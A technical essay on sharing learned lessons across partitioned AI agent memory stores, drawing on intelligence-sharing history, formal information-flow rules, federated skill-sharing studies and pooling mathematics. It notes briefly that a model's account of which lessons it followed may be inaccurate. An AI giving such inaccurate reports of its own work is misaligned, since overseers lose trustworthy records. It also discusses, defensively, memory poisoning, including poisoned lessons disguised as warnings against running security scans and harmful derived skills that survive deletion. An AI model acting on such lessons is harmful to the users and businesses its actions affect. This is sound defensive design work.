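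In June 2001, CIA and FBI officials met in New York with agents investigating the bombing of an American warship. The officials showed the agents photographs of Mihdhar but didn't tell them about his visa. In late August, after an FBI officer working at the CIA found the old messages, the bureau began looking for Mihdhar. One of the warship investigators asked to join the search, but FBI headquarters refused because he worked on criminal cases and the information came from intelligence.

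The Commission found that headquarters had misunderstood its own rules. The investigator could legally have searched for Mihdhar using all the information the FBI had. Years of warnings about the "wall" between intelligence and criminal work had made officials more cautious than the law required. A search filter would have applied the rule as written, though MemClaw's filters also had faults.

The FBI also had trouble sharing information internally. In July 2001, an agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis who had not seen the warning arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. No rule kept the warning from them, but it had gone to only a few offices and nobody had passed it on.

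The Commission criticized need-to-know for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also noted that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It wanted agencies to stop acting as owners of what they collected and to accept a "duty to the information", meaning a duty to make it available to others who could use it. It did not claim that better sharing would have stopped the attacks, since the plotters could have adapted.

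To do this, it proposed that the writer of an intelligence report separate the content from the details of how the agency got it, and start with the version that the most people could read. Readers could then ask for more, and the system would record who had seen what.

### Leaks after access widened

Agencies shared more after 2001, and some of what they shared became public. The State Department made many of its embassies' messages available on a secret military network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of these messages and gave them to WikiLeaks, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports. In response, the State Department cut off the network's access to its database.

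Two later leaks are weaker evidence against sharing. Edward Snowden, who took a vast number of National Security Agency documents in 2013, had worked as a systems administrator. Jack Teixeira, who posted military secrets in an online chat group before his arrest in 2023, worked in computer support for the Air National Guard. Both had broad access partly because they maintained the systems, so a stricter policy on sharing between agencies might not have stopped them.

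Manning's case also shows that permission to read differs from permission to copy everything. An analyst may need any one of 250,000 messages, but never all of them in a few weeks. Similarly, an agent that retrieves five lessons per task does not need to export the whole store, so an operator can open a partition to many agents and still limit how much each one retrieves.

Copies made for convenience can also let people bypass a boundary. Feynman describes a colleague at Los Alamos who got tired of walking to the guarded document vault and kept copies of everything in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman opened them by guessing that the combination was the first six digits of the constant e. Backups and search caches of a lesson store need the same protection as the store itself.

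### Three rules for the flow of information

Computer scientists have turned policies like these into formal rules that a program can enforce. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, dealt with military secrets. Each file and each user gets a level, such as confidential or secret, and a set of topics. Information may flow from A to B only if

level of A ≤ level of B, and B's topics include all of A's

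A user therefore can't read a file above their own level. A user working at a high level also can't write to a lower-level file, because that could pass a secret down, though secrets may move up. Under these rules, an Oak Ridge engineer without clearance for bomb physics could not have read a Los Alamos report on neutrons, and Feynman could not have put its contents into the plant's safety manual.

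Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, turned the rule round to protect reliability. Each file and user gets a level of trust, and information may flow from A to B only if

trust in A ≥ trust in B

Data may move from more trusted places to less trusted ones, but not the other way. For example, a hospital's infusion pumps may read doses from a table that pharmacists have checked, but not from a visitor's note, and the visitor can't change the table.

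*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) sets out a rule for consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any client, but once they have read Bank A's files, they can't read Bank B's. They can still read an oil company's files, because the oil company doesn't compete with either bank.

The rule also restricts writing. Otherwise, the consultant could put Bank A's plans into the oil company's file, and a colleague who advises Bank B and the same oil company could read them there. In a lesson store, the rule would forbid the nightly job that merges similar lessons from rival tenants. Unlike a human consultant, an agent can start each job with nothing left over from the last. If it did, it could still work for two rivals in turn.

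### Safe to publish, unsafe to follow

The first two rules restrict the flow of information in opposite directions. Suppose an organisation treats its headquarters as both its most secret and its most trusted place. The secrecy rule lets information move only towards headquarters, and the reliability rule lets it move only away. If the organisation enforces both rules with one set of labels, no information can pass between headquarters and the branches.

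Each lesson therefore needs two labels, one for how secret it is and one for how far agents can rely on it. The table shows both labels for four lessons.

| Lesson | Secrecy rule | Reliability rule |
|---|---|---|
| A public payment server rejects requests after midnight, as repeated tests confirm | May spread | May spread |
| An insurer's well-tested sign of a false claim | Must stay | May spread |
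| Advice from a web forum to resend any payment request that gets no reply | May spread | Must stay |
| One agent's guess about why a client lost a contract | Must stay | Must stay |

The advice from the forum contains no names, prices or secrets. A coding agent might try it on a test server, find that it works, and store it. But when a real payment request gets no reply, the provider may have taken the money and the reply been lost. An agent that resends the request could then charge the customer twice.

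A store that checks lessons only for secrets would approve this one immediately. It might even share it more widely than a better lesson, because it restricts access to the insurer's tested knowledge but allows anything public to be shared everywhere.

Under Biba's rule, the lesson would be labeled low-trust because it came from a forum, and agents that move money would read only high-trust lessons. Biba also described a variant in which a user who reads untrusted data drops to that data's trust level. An agent that had read the forum page could then write only low-trust lessons for the rest of that job, which would stop it from presenting the forum's advice as its own finding.

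This variant is safe, but it would waste many true and useful lessons. Agents read web pages all the time, so most of what they write would soon carry the lowest label. The label records where a lesson came from, which is only a rough guide to whether it is right.

### Letting warnings across

At Oak Ridge, the secrecy rule blocked a warning that the reliability rule would have allowed. The physics was secret, but it was well established and came from the people who knew most about it. The workers couldn't ask for it because they didn't know it existed. The officers who could have sent a warning had already concluded, from an incomplete understanding, that there was no danger.

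That is a reason to share safety warnings across partitions by default, even where other lessons stay separate. An operator who waits for agents to ask won't reach those that don't know they are at risk, and one who chooses which agents to warn may repeat the Army's mistake. Missing a warning can also cause a much larger loss than missing a shortcut.

The Commission's method of separating content from source would help keep such warnings from revealing secrets. For the team whose agent learned never to copy one service's test settings to the live system, the warning shared across the partition could leave out the service and the company but keep the reason: "Test settings can send live orders to a test account. Compare the two sets before copying." An agent elsewhere can then tell whether its own system has the same weakness.

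A rule is more useful when the reason for it is kept with it. On a later visit to Oak Ridge, Feynman pointed to a symbol he didn't recognise on a blueprint and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a flaw. They could do so because they now knew why uranium must not build up. An instruction to space out boxes would not have helped them with valves.

Attackers would soon learn to disguise poisoned lessons as warnings, such as "Never run the security scan before a release, because it deletes data." An operator could therefore let a warning cross partitions automatically only if following it means that an agent stops, makes a harmless check or consults a person. A person should review any warning against using a safeguard before it crosses.

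False warnings also waste agents' time, even when written in good faith. Suppose a warning leads agents in other partitions to spend five minutes on a check in each of 1,000 tasks, about 83 hours in all. If the warning is true, the checks prevent one accident that would take 500 hours to repair. Sharing the warning is worthwhile only if it has at least a one in six chance of being true. If the accident would take 5,000 hours to repair, a one in 60 chance is enough.

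## Letting lessons cross: shared skill updates and promotion tests

The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to share intelligence reports without revealing how they got them. Two systems from 2026 take a similar approach to lessons, borrowing from federated learning, in which several organisations train one model by exchanging changes to its weights while each keeps its own data. In the new systems, the organisations exchange changes to written skills instead.

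### Edits instead of records

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *FederatedSkill*, describe a system that works in rounds:

1. Each client's agent attempts a task with its own library of skills and receives a score.
2. The client's model reads a shortened record of the attempt and writes an edit to the library. The edit contains files to add, replace or delete, the score, and a sentence of explanation. The instructions tell the model to leave out values and identifiers that belong to one task.
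3. A server collects the edits but never the records. An agent there keeps a table of which client can do which kind of job. It also keeps notes on each client's model, such as that Qwen does well with short numbered steps and gets confused by long documents.
4. The agent then revises each client's library separately. It can adopt another client's skill as it stands, rewrite it to suit the client's model, or leave it out.

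The test used three clients on SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 workplace tasks in 20 families. In the baseline, each client improved its own skills without exchanging edits. With three identical GLM-5 clients, exchanging edits raised the average success rate from 37.4% to 45.8%. With one Qwen, one GLM and one Kimi client, success rates rose by 4.8 to 6.6 points when all three used the same agent software, and by 3.0 to 6.0 points when each used different software. These gains equal 5 to 14 more tasks per client. The 44.4% improvement in the paper's abstract is for the Kimi client on one family of tasks, where it went from four successes in nine to eight.

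That family was production planning, and one of its tasks shows what Kimi gained. The task gave the backlog and the first week's demand as a single total. When Kimi learned alone, its skill included an instruction to check afterwards that the two figures added up, but the agent entered the whole total as backlog and then added the demand again. In the exchange, the Qwen client had already met this problem and written a formula that subtracts the demand from the total. The formula worked only for week 4 at first, but the client generalised it two rounds later. Kimi's agent received the formula and passed the task.

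The researchers also tried giving every client the same skill, using five of the families, with 41 tasks in all. The table converts their percentages into tasks solved.

| Client | Learning alone | One common skill | Library fitted to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

The common skill added 5 successes across the three clients, and the fitted libraries added 18. An operator with several model families may therefore do better to rewrite lessons for each family than to separate the families or give them all the same text. However, the five families in this comparison may make the method look better than it is. When all the clients used the same agent software, as they did here, exchange lowered no scores in these five families but lowered some in others. When the clients used different software, exchange lowered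 four scores even in these five.

In another family, one loss with different software came from a table of field names that the GLM client had written for comparing datasets. The table covered four industries, including retail and schools, but not data-centre hardware, the subject of the next task. The server passed the table to Kimi but not to Qwen. Kimi fell back on a generic name, "removed_ids", where the task required "decommissioned_servers", and failed. Qwen read the names from the task and passed. The server had rated the table by the score of the attempt that produced it, and the procedure does not test a revised library before clients use it.

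### What an edit reveals

To measure disclosure, Yang and colleagues used a model to identify 1,123 sensitive items in the clients' work records. The edits revealed 5.1% of them, compared with 52% for plain summaries of the same records. The leaked items were mostly constants and internal identifiers from the tasks, and none were bank account numbers or prices. The researchers also planted six fake personal details, such as names and an email address, in nine records, and none appeared in the resulting edits.

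This audit counts facts, but a competitor may care more about the procedure, which is what an edit contains. In another test, a model tried to reconstruct the original task from the edit alone. Its descriptions scored 0.53 for similarity to the real task, compared with 0.36 when it worked from an unrelated edit and 0.80 from a plain summary. The 0.53 is about 40% of the way from the unrelated edit's score to the summary's, though Yang and colleagues consider it close to the unrelated edit's. A competitor could probably learn something about what a client is working on. The system also assumes a trusted server and honest clients.

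### One document with a version history

In *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), clients also send edits, but they all share one skill document. The name comes from Git, a program software teams use to record and merge code changes. Each edit either replaces an existing rule or adds a new one after it, and includes a note explaining which failures prompted the change. A model on the server merges the edits into a candidate document and records what it did with each edit.

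Every client then runs the candidate on its own test tasks and returns only the score. The server publishes the candidate if its overall score is at least as high as the current version's. Otherwise, everyone keeps the current version.

The experiment had ten clients, three of which contributed in each round, and tested three models on question answering, mathematics and reading documents. The shared document beat learning alone in all nine combinations of model and task, by an average of 4.3 points. It typically scored within a point of a single learner with everyone's data. Learning alone could even lower scores. On question answering, Gemini scored 79.2% with no skill, 77.2% with skills that clients developed alone, and 87.3% with the shared document.

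Testing a candidate on the clients' own tasks is an advantage over FederatedSkill. It might still have missed the table of field names, because catching it required a client with a test task from an industry that the table left out. The overall score can also hide harm to one client. If nine clients gain one point each and the tenth loses eight, the average still rises by 0.1 and the server publishes the change. Since the server receives each client's score, an operator could reject any candidate that lowers any client's score by more than a set amount. Lan and colleagues suggest a common core with additions for each client, but they have not built it.

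Their server also keeps notes on edits that clients tried and found useless. Only the models that write and merge edits read these notes. When the researchers withheld them from the models writing edits, success on question answering fell from 78.6% to 76.9%. A lesson store could keep similar notes so that a rejected lesson isn't added again in different words.

### Testing lessons one at a time and together

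ShareMem's admission thresholds judged a lesson by the attempt it came from, but a successful attempt can still produce a bad lesson. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the lesson itself in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*. Their agent worked through 50 hard command-line tasks five times, writing new skills after each round. When it kept every skill, its success rate rose from 48% to 62% by the third round, then fell to 50% by the fifth, when it had 179 skills.

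In the gated version, a new skill starts in a tier called Cold, which no agent reads. It moves to Warm if it passes three checks:

- The file has the required format.
- An agent with the skill does at least as well on 14 held-out tasks as an agent without it.
- A model finds no invented facts, unsafe advice or contradictions with existing skills.

The last step tests the Warm skills together. Starting from an empty set, the software adds whichever skill raises the success rate most, and stops when none raises it further. Agents read only the chosen skills, which form the Hot tier.

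Joint testing matters because two lessons that are harmless alone can conflict. For example, "Save intermediate results in the temporary folder" and "Empty the temporary folder after each step" are each reasonable, but an agent that follows both deletes its intermediate results.

The gated agent improved in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills. The researchers then removed one check at a time.

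| Check removed | Success in round five | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37 |
| Format | 70% | 37 |
| Model's review | 68% | 40 |
| Joint test | 64% | 58 |
| Trial on held-out tasks | 62% | 45 |

One task is worth two points here, so the smaller differences mean little. The skills also came from these same tasks. On 25 new tasks, the gated skills raised the same model's success from 32% to 44%, or three more tasks. On 200 simpler command-line problems, the agent scored 69.0% with the gated skills, 65.5% with the ungated ones, and 57.5% with three basic hand-written skills. Gating seems to help with new work too, but by much less than the 22-point gap on the original tasks.

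A trial also shows only how a lesson affects the tasks tested, so a trial on fourteen coding tasks can't show that the lesson will mislead agents that process invoices. Before promoting a lesson, an operator should therefore test it on tasks from the partitions that will receive it, as FedSkillGit's clients do.

### Support from independent sources

If there are no good test tasks, an operator can check how many sources support a lesson. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that requires evidence from at least three users and three separate groups of records. The gate rejects a lesson if one source supplies most of the evidence, and it penalises records with very similar wording.

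In a small trial, the gate blocked all 25 planted lessons whose evidence came from a single group and accepted the only lesson tested that had varied support. One accepted lesson gives almost no indication of how many good ones the gate would refuse. The trial also assumed that the evidence was already correctly grouped, and Chen and colleagues warn that coordinated accounts could look like independent users. Counting tenants instead of users would make it harder to fake independent support, because each tenant has a contract with the service.

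A lesson can be false even when many honest sources agree on it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* describes a rule that an agent at IBM derived in many separate tasks. The rule was to fetch a list page by page until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned five items at a time by default, so the agent mistook the first page for the last and missed the rest. The tasks all involved the same model and the same simulated apps, so they could easily lead to the same mistake. A person fixed the rule by telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty.

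A simple calculation shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose a false lesson passes the tests in one partition with probability 0.1. If three partitions test it independently, it passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. But suppose there is also a probability of 0.02 that something all three use, such as the model that writes their lessons, makes all of them accept it. Then

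risk = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

where c is the probability of the shared cause, p is the probability of passing in one partition without it, and n is the number of partitions.

| Partitions that must confirm | Risk with no shared cause | Risk with a shared cause of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.020 |

With the shared cause, three confirmations leave a risk about 20 times higher than if they were independent, and further confirmations hardly reduce it. Halving the probability of the shared cause to 0.01 would cut the risk to 0.011. An operator should therefore look for confirmations from different kinds of sources, such as a partition that uses another model to write its lessons or gets its information from another website.

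Requiring confirmation also holds back good lessons. If a true lesson passes in each partition with probability 0.8, it passes in all three partitions only 51% of the time. Many useful lessons come up only once. In IBM's tests with DeepSeek, 144 of the agent's 191 guidelines rested on a single lesson. All 191 raised task success from 79.8% to 89.3%, while the 47 with more support raised it to 85.7%, so requiring a second source would have lost more than a third of the gain. The operator can recover some of that by letting a partition use its own unconfirmed lessons while they wait for promotion.

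### When confirmations become circular

Confirmations from different partitions are independent only if the agents in each partition learned the lesson without being given it. Suppose three tenants discover that a payment provider's test server rejects requests for ten minutes after midnight, and the operator promotes the lesson, so all agents now wait until 12:10 a.m. A month later, records from 40 other tenants show that agents waited and then succeeded, and models reading those records write the same lesson 40 more times.

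The lesson still has only three sources, though it now appears to have 43. There will also be no record of whether the provider has repaired its server. This is the self-reinforcing error that Du describes. Chen and colleagues warn of this loop but did not measure it, because their experiments stopped after one round of learning.

FederatedSkill has the same problem from its second round on, because by then clients have read one another's skills. If two clients later agree, one may have learned from the other.

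To avoid this, the store can record which lessons an agent had in its input during each task. It should count a confirmation only if the agent had not read the lesson or anything derived from it. The operator can also withhold a promoted lesson from a small random share of agents and compare their results with those of the other agents. Some of the agents without the lesson would have sent requests after midnight and found that they worked.

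### Recalling a lesson

If a promoted lesson turns out to be false, deleting it is not enough, because agents may have used it to write other lessons. Deletion for privacy has the same problem. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a memory system that wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages, and points out that deleting a message leaves the memories written from it in place.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave agents invented secrets, had software summarise the messages, and then deleted the originals. A single question still recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. The summaries repeated the messages word for word, so a real system might leak less often. When the software also removed or rebuilt every summary that listed the deleted message as a source, the agents no longer revealed the secrets. Skills can also outlast their sources. Ying, Wu and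 colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, found that 80% of the harmful effects carried by derived skills remained after the source records were deleted.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested what happens after someone deletes or corrects a source, or a tool changes. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use. The researchers' method first withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and republishes only items that pass a check. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes rebuilding conversation summaries in a similar way.

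Rebuilding often fails for lack of other evidence. After a deletion, Zhao and colleagues could restore only 22% of the items eligible for repair on one benchmark and 5% on another. A store can therefore lose many correct lessons in a recall.

Their method depends on provenance because it can withdraw only items it can trace to their sources. When the researchers removed 1% of the links between items and their sources, 18% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 62% did. These results are roughly what we would expect if each item were about 20 links from its source and any missing link hid it, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ is 18%.

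Such links are easy to lose. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that systems that condense memories into summaries may have already destroyed the links needed for a deletion. IBM's developers found that an earlier version of their software dropped source information without raising an error when it merged lessons. They now test for this automatically.

Shang and colleagues measured the effect of incomplete recall. Their ungated agent had lost 12.3 points between its best round and its last. Deleting the eight skills that caused the trouble recovered 1.7 points, and also deleting every skill the agent had written with those eight in its input recovered 6.7. In one case, a bad skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had led to two more, for merging and for reordering changes. Deleting the first skill left the other two in place, and they kept causing failures.

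Restoring a saved copy of the third round's skills would bring back the earlier performance, though the agent would lose everything it learned afterwards. Shang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no later clean-up can restore that performance, but their result is a good reason to test lessons before promoting them.

It also complicates provenance. If every agent reads a promoted lesson, nearly every later lesson will have been written with it in the agent's input. If the promoted lesson proves false, recalling all of those later lessons would empty much of the store. A record of which lessons the agent followed would narrow the search, though a model's own account of this may be wrong. An operator could suspend lessons that clearly build on the false one and retest the rest.

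When the store serves several tenants, a lesson's provenance can reveal who wrote it. The operator can give each promoted lesson a number and keep the list of authors private. A tenant that rewrites the lesson for its own agents keeps the number on its version, so the operator can still find that version in a recall.

### Tips, warnings and client facts

One promotion rule would not suit every lesson. The table gives a reasonable starting point for three kinds.

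| | Ordinary tip | Urgent safety warning | Lesson containing client facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it crosses | Two or three independent confirmations and a trial on the receivers' tasks | One credible report with a reason | Removal of the facts and the client's approval |
| How it crosses | In stages | To every partition at once, marked as unconfirmed | As a new, general lesson |
| Afterwards | Recall if results get worse | Expires unless someone confirms it | Recall if the client withdraws approval |

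If an ordinary tip saves each agent five minutes, delaying it by a month loses some time but does no other harm. The operator can therefore look for confirmation from different models before releasing the tip in stages.

Requiring three independent confirmations of a safety warning could mean waiting for three accidents. At Oak Ridge, the first might have been a fatal burst of radiation. If following a warning can do no serious harm, the operator can send it first and check it afterwards. Checking doesn't require another accident. For example, an engineer can use a copy of the system to confirm a warning that test settings can send live orders to a test account. Giving unconfirmed warnings an expiry date keeps them from piling up until agents spend more time on checks than on work.

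Client facts have to be removed from a lesson before it is shared, however much evidence supports the lesson. In FedSkillGit's privacy filter, a model first replaces names and identifiers with labels such as "{ENTITY}". A check then compares the result with a list of private values from the client's own data and sends it back if any remain. With the replacement step, 81% of edits passed the check on the first attempt, compared with 33% without it.

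The filter catches only listed values, so it could pass a secret procedure that contains none of them. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that someone might infer private information from a series of accepted edits. The client should therefore approve the general version before anyone else sees it, including the tenants whose agents would test it. The new lesson then needs the same confirmations as any other tip, because removing the client's facts may also remove the conditions that made it true.

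## How many partitions, and along which line: a worked calculation

Promotion reduces the drawbacks of a boundary, but an operator still has to decide how many partitions to create and whether to divide them by tenant, task or model family. Two short calculations can help. The first weighs relearning against contamination to find the number of partitions, and the second shows when groups of agents differ enough to need separate lessons. Both use invented numbers, so the useful result is how the answers change as the inputs do.

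### The number of partitions

Suppose an operator divides a store into k equal partitions. Some lessons hold everywhere, and agents in each partition have to learn them again. This costs C dollars a month for each partition, or Ck in total. In an undivided store, bad lessons would reach every agent and do D dollars of harm a month. With k partitions, each bad lesson reaches only 1/k of the agents, like a fault in an isolated software cell, so the harm falls to D/k. Then

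cost = Ck + D/k

Adding partitions raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

best k = √(D/C)

If C is 1,000 and D is 100,000, the best k is √100, or 10. The last column of the table shows what happens if 30% of the contamination crosses every boundary, for example because one faulty prompt writes the lessons for all partitions.

| Partitions | Relearning | Contamination | Total | Total if 30% crosses |
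|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 49,000 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 12,500 | 20,500 | 46,750 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 47,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 53,500 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 130,700 |

The total changes little near the best k. Using half or twice the best number of partitions raises the total by only 25%, and because the best k depends on the square root of D, an operator has to misjudge D by a factor of four to be that far off. Factories have used a formula of the same form since 1913 to decide how much stock to order at a time.

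With the 30% included, the cost becomes

cost = Ck + 0.3D + 0.7D/k

and the best k falls to √70, or about 8. Boundaries now prevent less harm, so fewer of them are worth their cost. Whatever k is, 30,000 of the cost remains. Halving the share that crosses would save about 13,000 a month, while going from five partitions to eight saves about 2,000.

### Testing the assumptions

Partitions are rarely the same size. Suppose one of the ten holds half the agents and the other nine split the rest evenly. If every agent is equally likely to write a bad lesson, contamination falls to 28% of D instead of 10%, and the total rises from 20,000 to about 37,800. Splitting the largest partition in half would add 1,000 of relearning and prevent 12,500 of harm. An operator with uneven partitions should consider splitting the largest one before adding boundaries elsewhere.

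When problems are uncommon, the formula overstates how much relearning many small partitions cause, because its relearning term counts every common lesson as needed in every partition. A problem that comes up 20 times a month across the whole service can occur in at most 20 partitions that month. With 100 equal partitions, it would occur in about 18.

The calculation also assumes that bad lessons arise independently in different partitions. Harm from a shared source, such as a web page that misleads agents in all ten partitions, belongs in the share that crosses partitions.

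The simple formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of agents reached, and this is the assumption most likely to cause trouble. If one agent pays an invoice twice, the company can ask for the money back, but if a thousand agents do it on the same night, the company may run out of cash. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of agents, and the operator has measured contamination costs of 10,000 a month in a store with ten partitions. The best number of partitions rises only from 10 to about 13, but merging all ten would cost about 1,001,000 a month instead of the 101,000 given by the simple formula. The formula is therefore safer for adjusting the number of partitions than for deciding whether to merge them all.

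Harm can also vary greatly from one incident to the next. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled two power grids in which an overloaded point passes its load to its neighbours. Most failures in such a model are small, but a few are enormous. Adding some links between the grids cut one grid's chance of a large failure by 70%, because the other grid absorbed some of the load, but adding more links raised the chance again.

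The benefit in this trade-off doesn't carry over to a lesson store, because lessons are copied, whereas load moves. The uneven harm may well carry over, which would make D hard to measure. Suppose a typical incident does 1,000 units of harm and one in a hundred does 200,000. An operator with 30 incidents on record has a 74% chance of having seen none of the large ones, and would then estimate the average harm at a third of its true value. The effect of this error is again limited, because the best number of partitions depends on the square root of D. The operator would choose too few partitions by a factor of about 1.7, and the total loss would be about 15% higher than necessary.

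### When to pool tenants' results

The formula gives the number of partitions but not where to draw them. With 20 tenants, four kinds of task and three model families, dividing by task and family gives twelve partitions, the closest match to the formula's answer of ten. Dividing along all three lines would give 240 partitions and cost about 240,000, more than twice as much as leaving the store undivided. But dividing by task and family doesn't help if lessons work the same way for every task and family and differ only between tenants.

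Suppose the operator wants to estimate, for each tenant, the share of tasks the tenant's agents complete when they follow a lesson. Each tenant has n trials, meaning uses of the lesson with a known result. Let s be the noise variance, the variance of a single result due to chance. For a task that succeeds about half the time, s is 0.25. Let t be the variance between tenants' true success rates. If t is 0.01, a tenant's rate typically differs from the average by 10 percentage points.

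Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out the expected error when organisations make this kind of estimate alone or together. For M tenants with equal numbers of trials, the mean squared errors are

separate = s/n

pooled = s/(Mn) + t × (M − 1)/M

A tenant's own average is noisy when n is small. The pooled average has M times as many trials behind it, so there is much less noise, but it gives every tenant the same answer even though their true rates differ. Pooling has the lower error when

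n < s/t

The number of tenants cancels out of this condition. In the example, the threshold is 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 25 trials per tenant. The table shows the errors with 20 tenants. Its last column gives the error for a weighted mix of a tenant's own average and the common average, assuming the operator knows the true common average.

| Trials per tenant | Separate | Pooled | Weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
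| 5 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0096 | 0.002 |

At five trials, the typical error is about 22 percentage points with separate estimates and 11 with a pooled one. At 100 trials, pooling is much worse than separate estimates, because the tenants' own records are good enough to show how the tenants differ. The ShareMem results in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern, since the gain from sharing disappeared once users had enough experience of their own.

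### Partial pooling

The weighted mix is called partial pooling. For each tenant, the estimate is

estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × common average

where w = n ÷ (n + s/t)

With five trials, w is 5 ÷ 30, so the tenant's own results get a sixth of the weight. With 25 trials they get half, and with 100 they get four fifths. A tenant moves gradually from the common answer to its own, so the operator doesn't have to switch it from a shared store to a private one at a fixed point.

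The operator usually has to estimate the common average from the same trials. By Donahue and Kleinberg's formula, this raises the mix's error at five trials from 0.008 to about 0.010, which is still lower than the error from full pooling.

Insurers set premiums this way. Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, derives the same weight for combining a customer's own claims with the average for similar customers. The customer's record counts for more when there is more of it or when customers in the group differ more, and for less when claims vary more by chance. Dean warns that the weight is no longer optimal when s and t are estimates, as they normally are.

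Partial pooling also predicted better on real data. Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, used it to predict radon levels in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties. The prediction error was 0.84 with one estimate for the whole state, 0.86 with separate estimates for each county, and 0.79 with partial pooling. One county had only two measured houses, and its separate estimate was implausibly high.

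Gelman also used soil uranium to predict averages for counties with no measurements. This cut the error from 0.50 with complete pooling to 0.40. Similarly, before a new tenant has any trials, an operator may be able to use its industry and software to identify which existing tenants it is likely to resemble.

The gain can be much larger when each record is short. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used 18 baseball players' batting averages after 45 at-bats each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Moving every player's average towards the group's cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale adjusted to make the noise equal across players. The estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players.

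One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, known from earlier seasons as an exceptional hitter. He had hit .400 so far and went on to hit .346, but partial pooling predicted only .290. When Efron and Morris limited how far an estimate could move from a player's own record, the prediction for Clemente rose to .334 and the total error fell slightly further. A similar limit would give some protection to a tenant with an unusual business. The limit can also keep an estimate too close to a record that was a fluke. Thurman Munson had hit only .178 but later hit .316, and the limit made his estimate worse.

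### Mixing lessons instead of numbers

A store can average the scores used to choose which sentences an agent reads, though it can't average the sentences themselves. XferAgent's formula for combining a reader's own results with other agents' results is partial pooling, with a constant κ in place of s/t. Operators who measure s and t can calculate κ instead of guessing it. A κ of 4 suits agents whose true success rates typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points. If the typical difference is 10 points, κ should be about 25.

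A store can also mix lessons by filling an agent's limited reading space in order of scope. ShareMem first takes lessons about the current website, from both the user's own store and the shared one, then fills any remaining space with broader lessons. Hu and colleagues found that agents did better with this ordering than with all lessons ranked together by similarity, at every size of reading space they tested.

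In federated learning, *Model-sharing Games* shows why a single pooled model suits some participants badly. In one example with a threshold of 10 samples, two organisations have 5 samples each and a third has 25. Each small organisation has an error of 2.00 alone, 1.55 if all three pool, and 1.50 if the two small ones pool only with each other. The large one has an error of 0.40 alone and 0.41 in the full group. If every sample has equal weight, the small organisations should therefore pool with each other and the large one should stay out. If each organisation can choose how much weight to give the common model, all three do better by joining than by working alone.

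*Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) describes a newer system that adjusts the weight separately for each category that a client's model recognises. A client relies mainly on its own examples of a category when it has many, and on the shared average when it has few. In a lesson store, one tenant could similarly rely on its own results for invoices and on everyone's for travel bookings.

### Comparing tenants, tasks and model families

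The same test can compare possible lines. Suppose the operator has 240 trials of lessons about checking documents, spread evenly over 20 tenants, four kinds of task and three model families. Again with s at 0.25:

| Line | Trials in each group | Variance between groups, t | Threshold, s/t | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 12 | 0.01 | 25 | Pooled |
| Kind of task | 60 | 0.04 | 6 | Separate |
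| Model family | 80 | 0.0025 | 100 | Pooled |

The operator should partition these lessons by task and pool them across tenants and model families, unless confidentiality requires a tenant boundary. The best partition may differ for other types of lesson. For example, advice on how to write code may vary little between tenants but a great deal between models, as it did with the small Qwen model's spreadsheet skill.

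The calculation covers only differences in how well legitimate lessons work. A poisoned lesson can do harm everywhere, so t would be small and the test would favour pooling. The operator still needs the contamination term in the formula for k to account for poisoning.

### Confidentiality as a constraint

If the formula included disclosure as another cost, with a probability and a price, disclosing a tenant's secrets would count as worthwhile whenever the benefit to others was large enough. Suppose sharing an insurer's method for spotting false claims would save 19 other tenants 5,000 a month each, and the operator puts the expected loss to the insurer at 50,000. The formula would show a net gain of 45,000 from sharing. But the insurer would bear the whole loss without having agreed to it, and some of the gains would go to its competitors.

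The operator is also badly placed to put a price on a leak, because the insurer knows better what its method is worth and has no reason to explain this in detail. The operator can at least try to withdraw a false lesson, but it can't take back a secret once a competitor has learned it.

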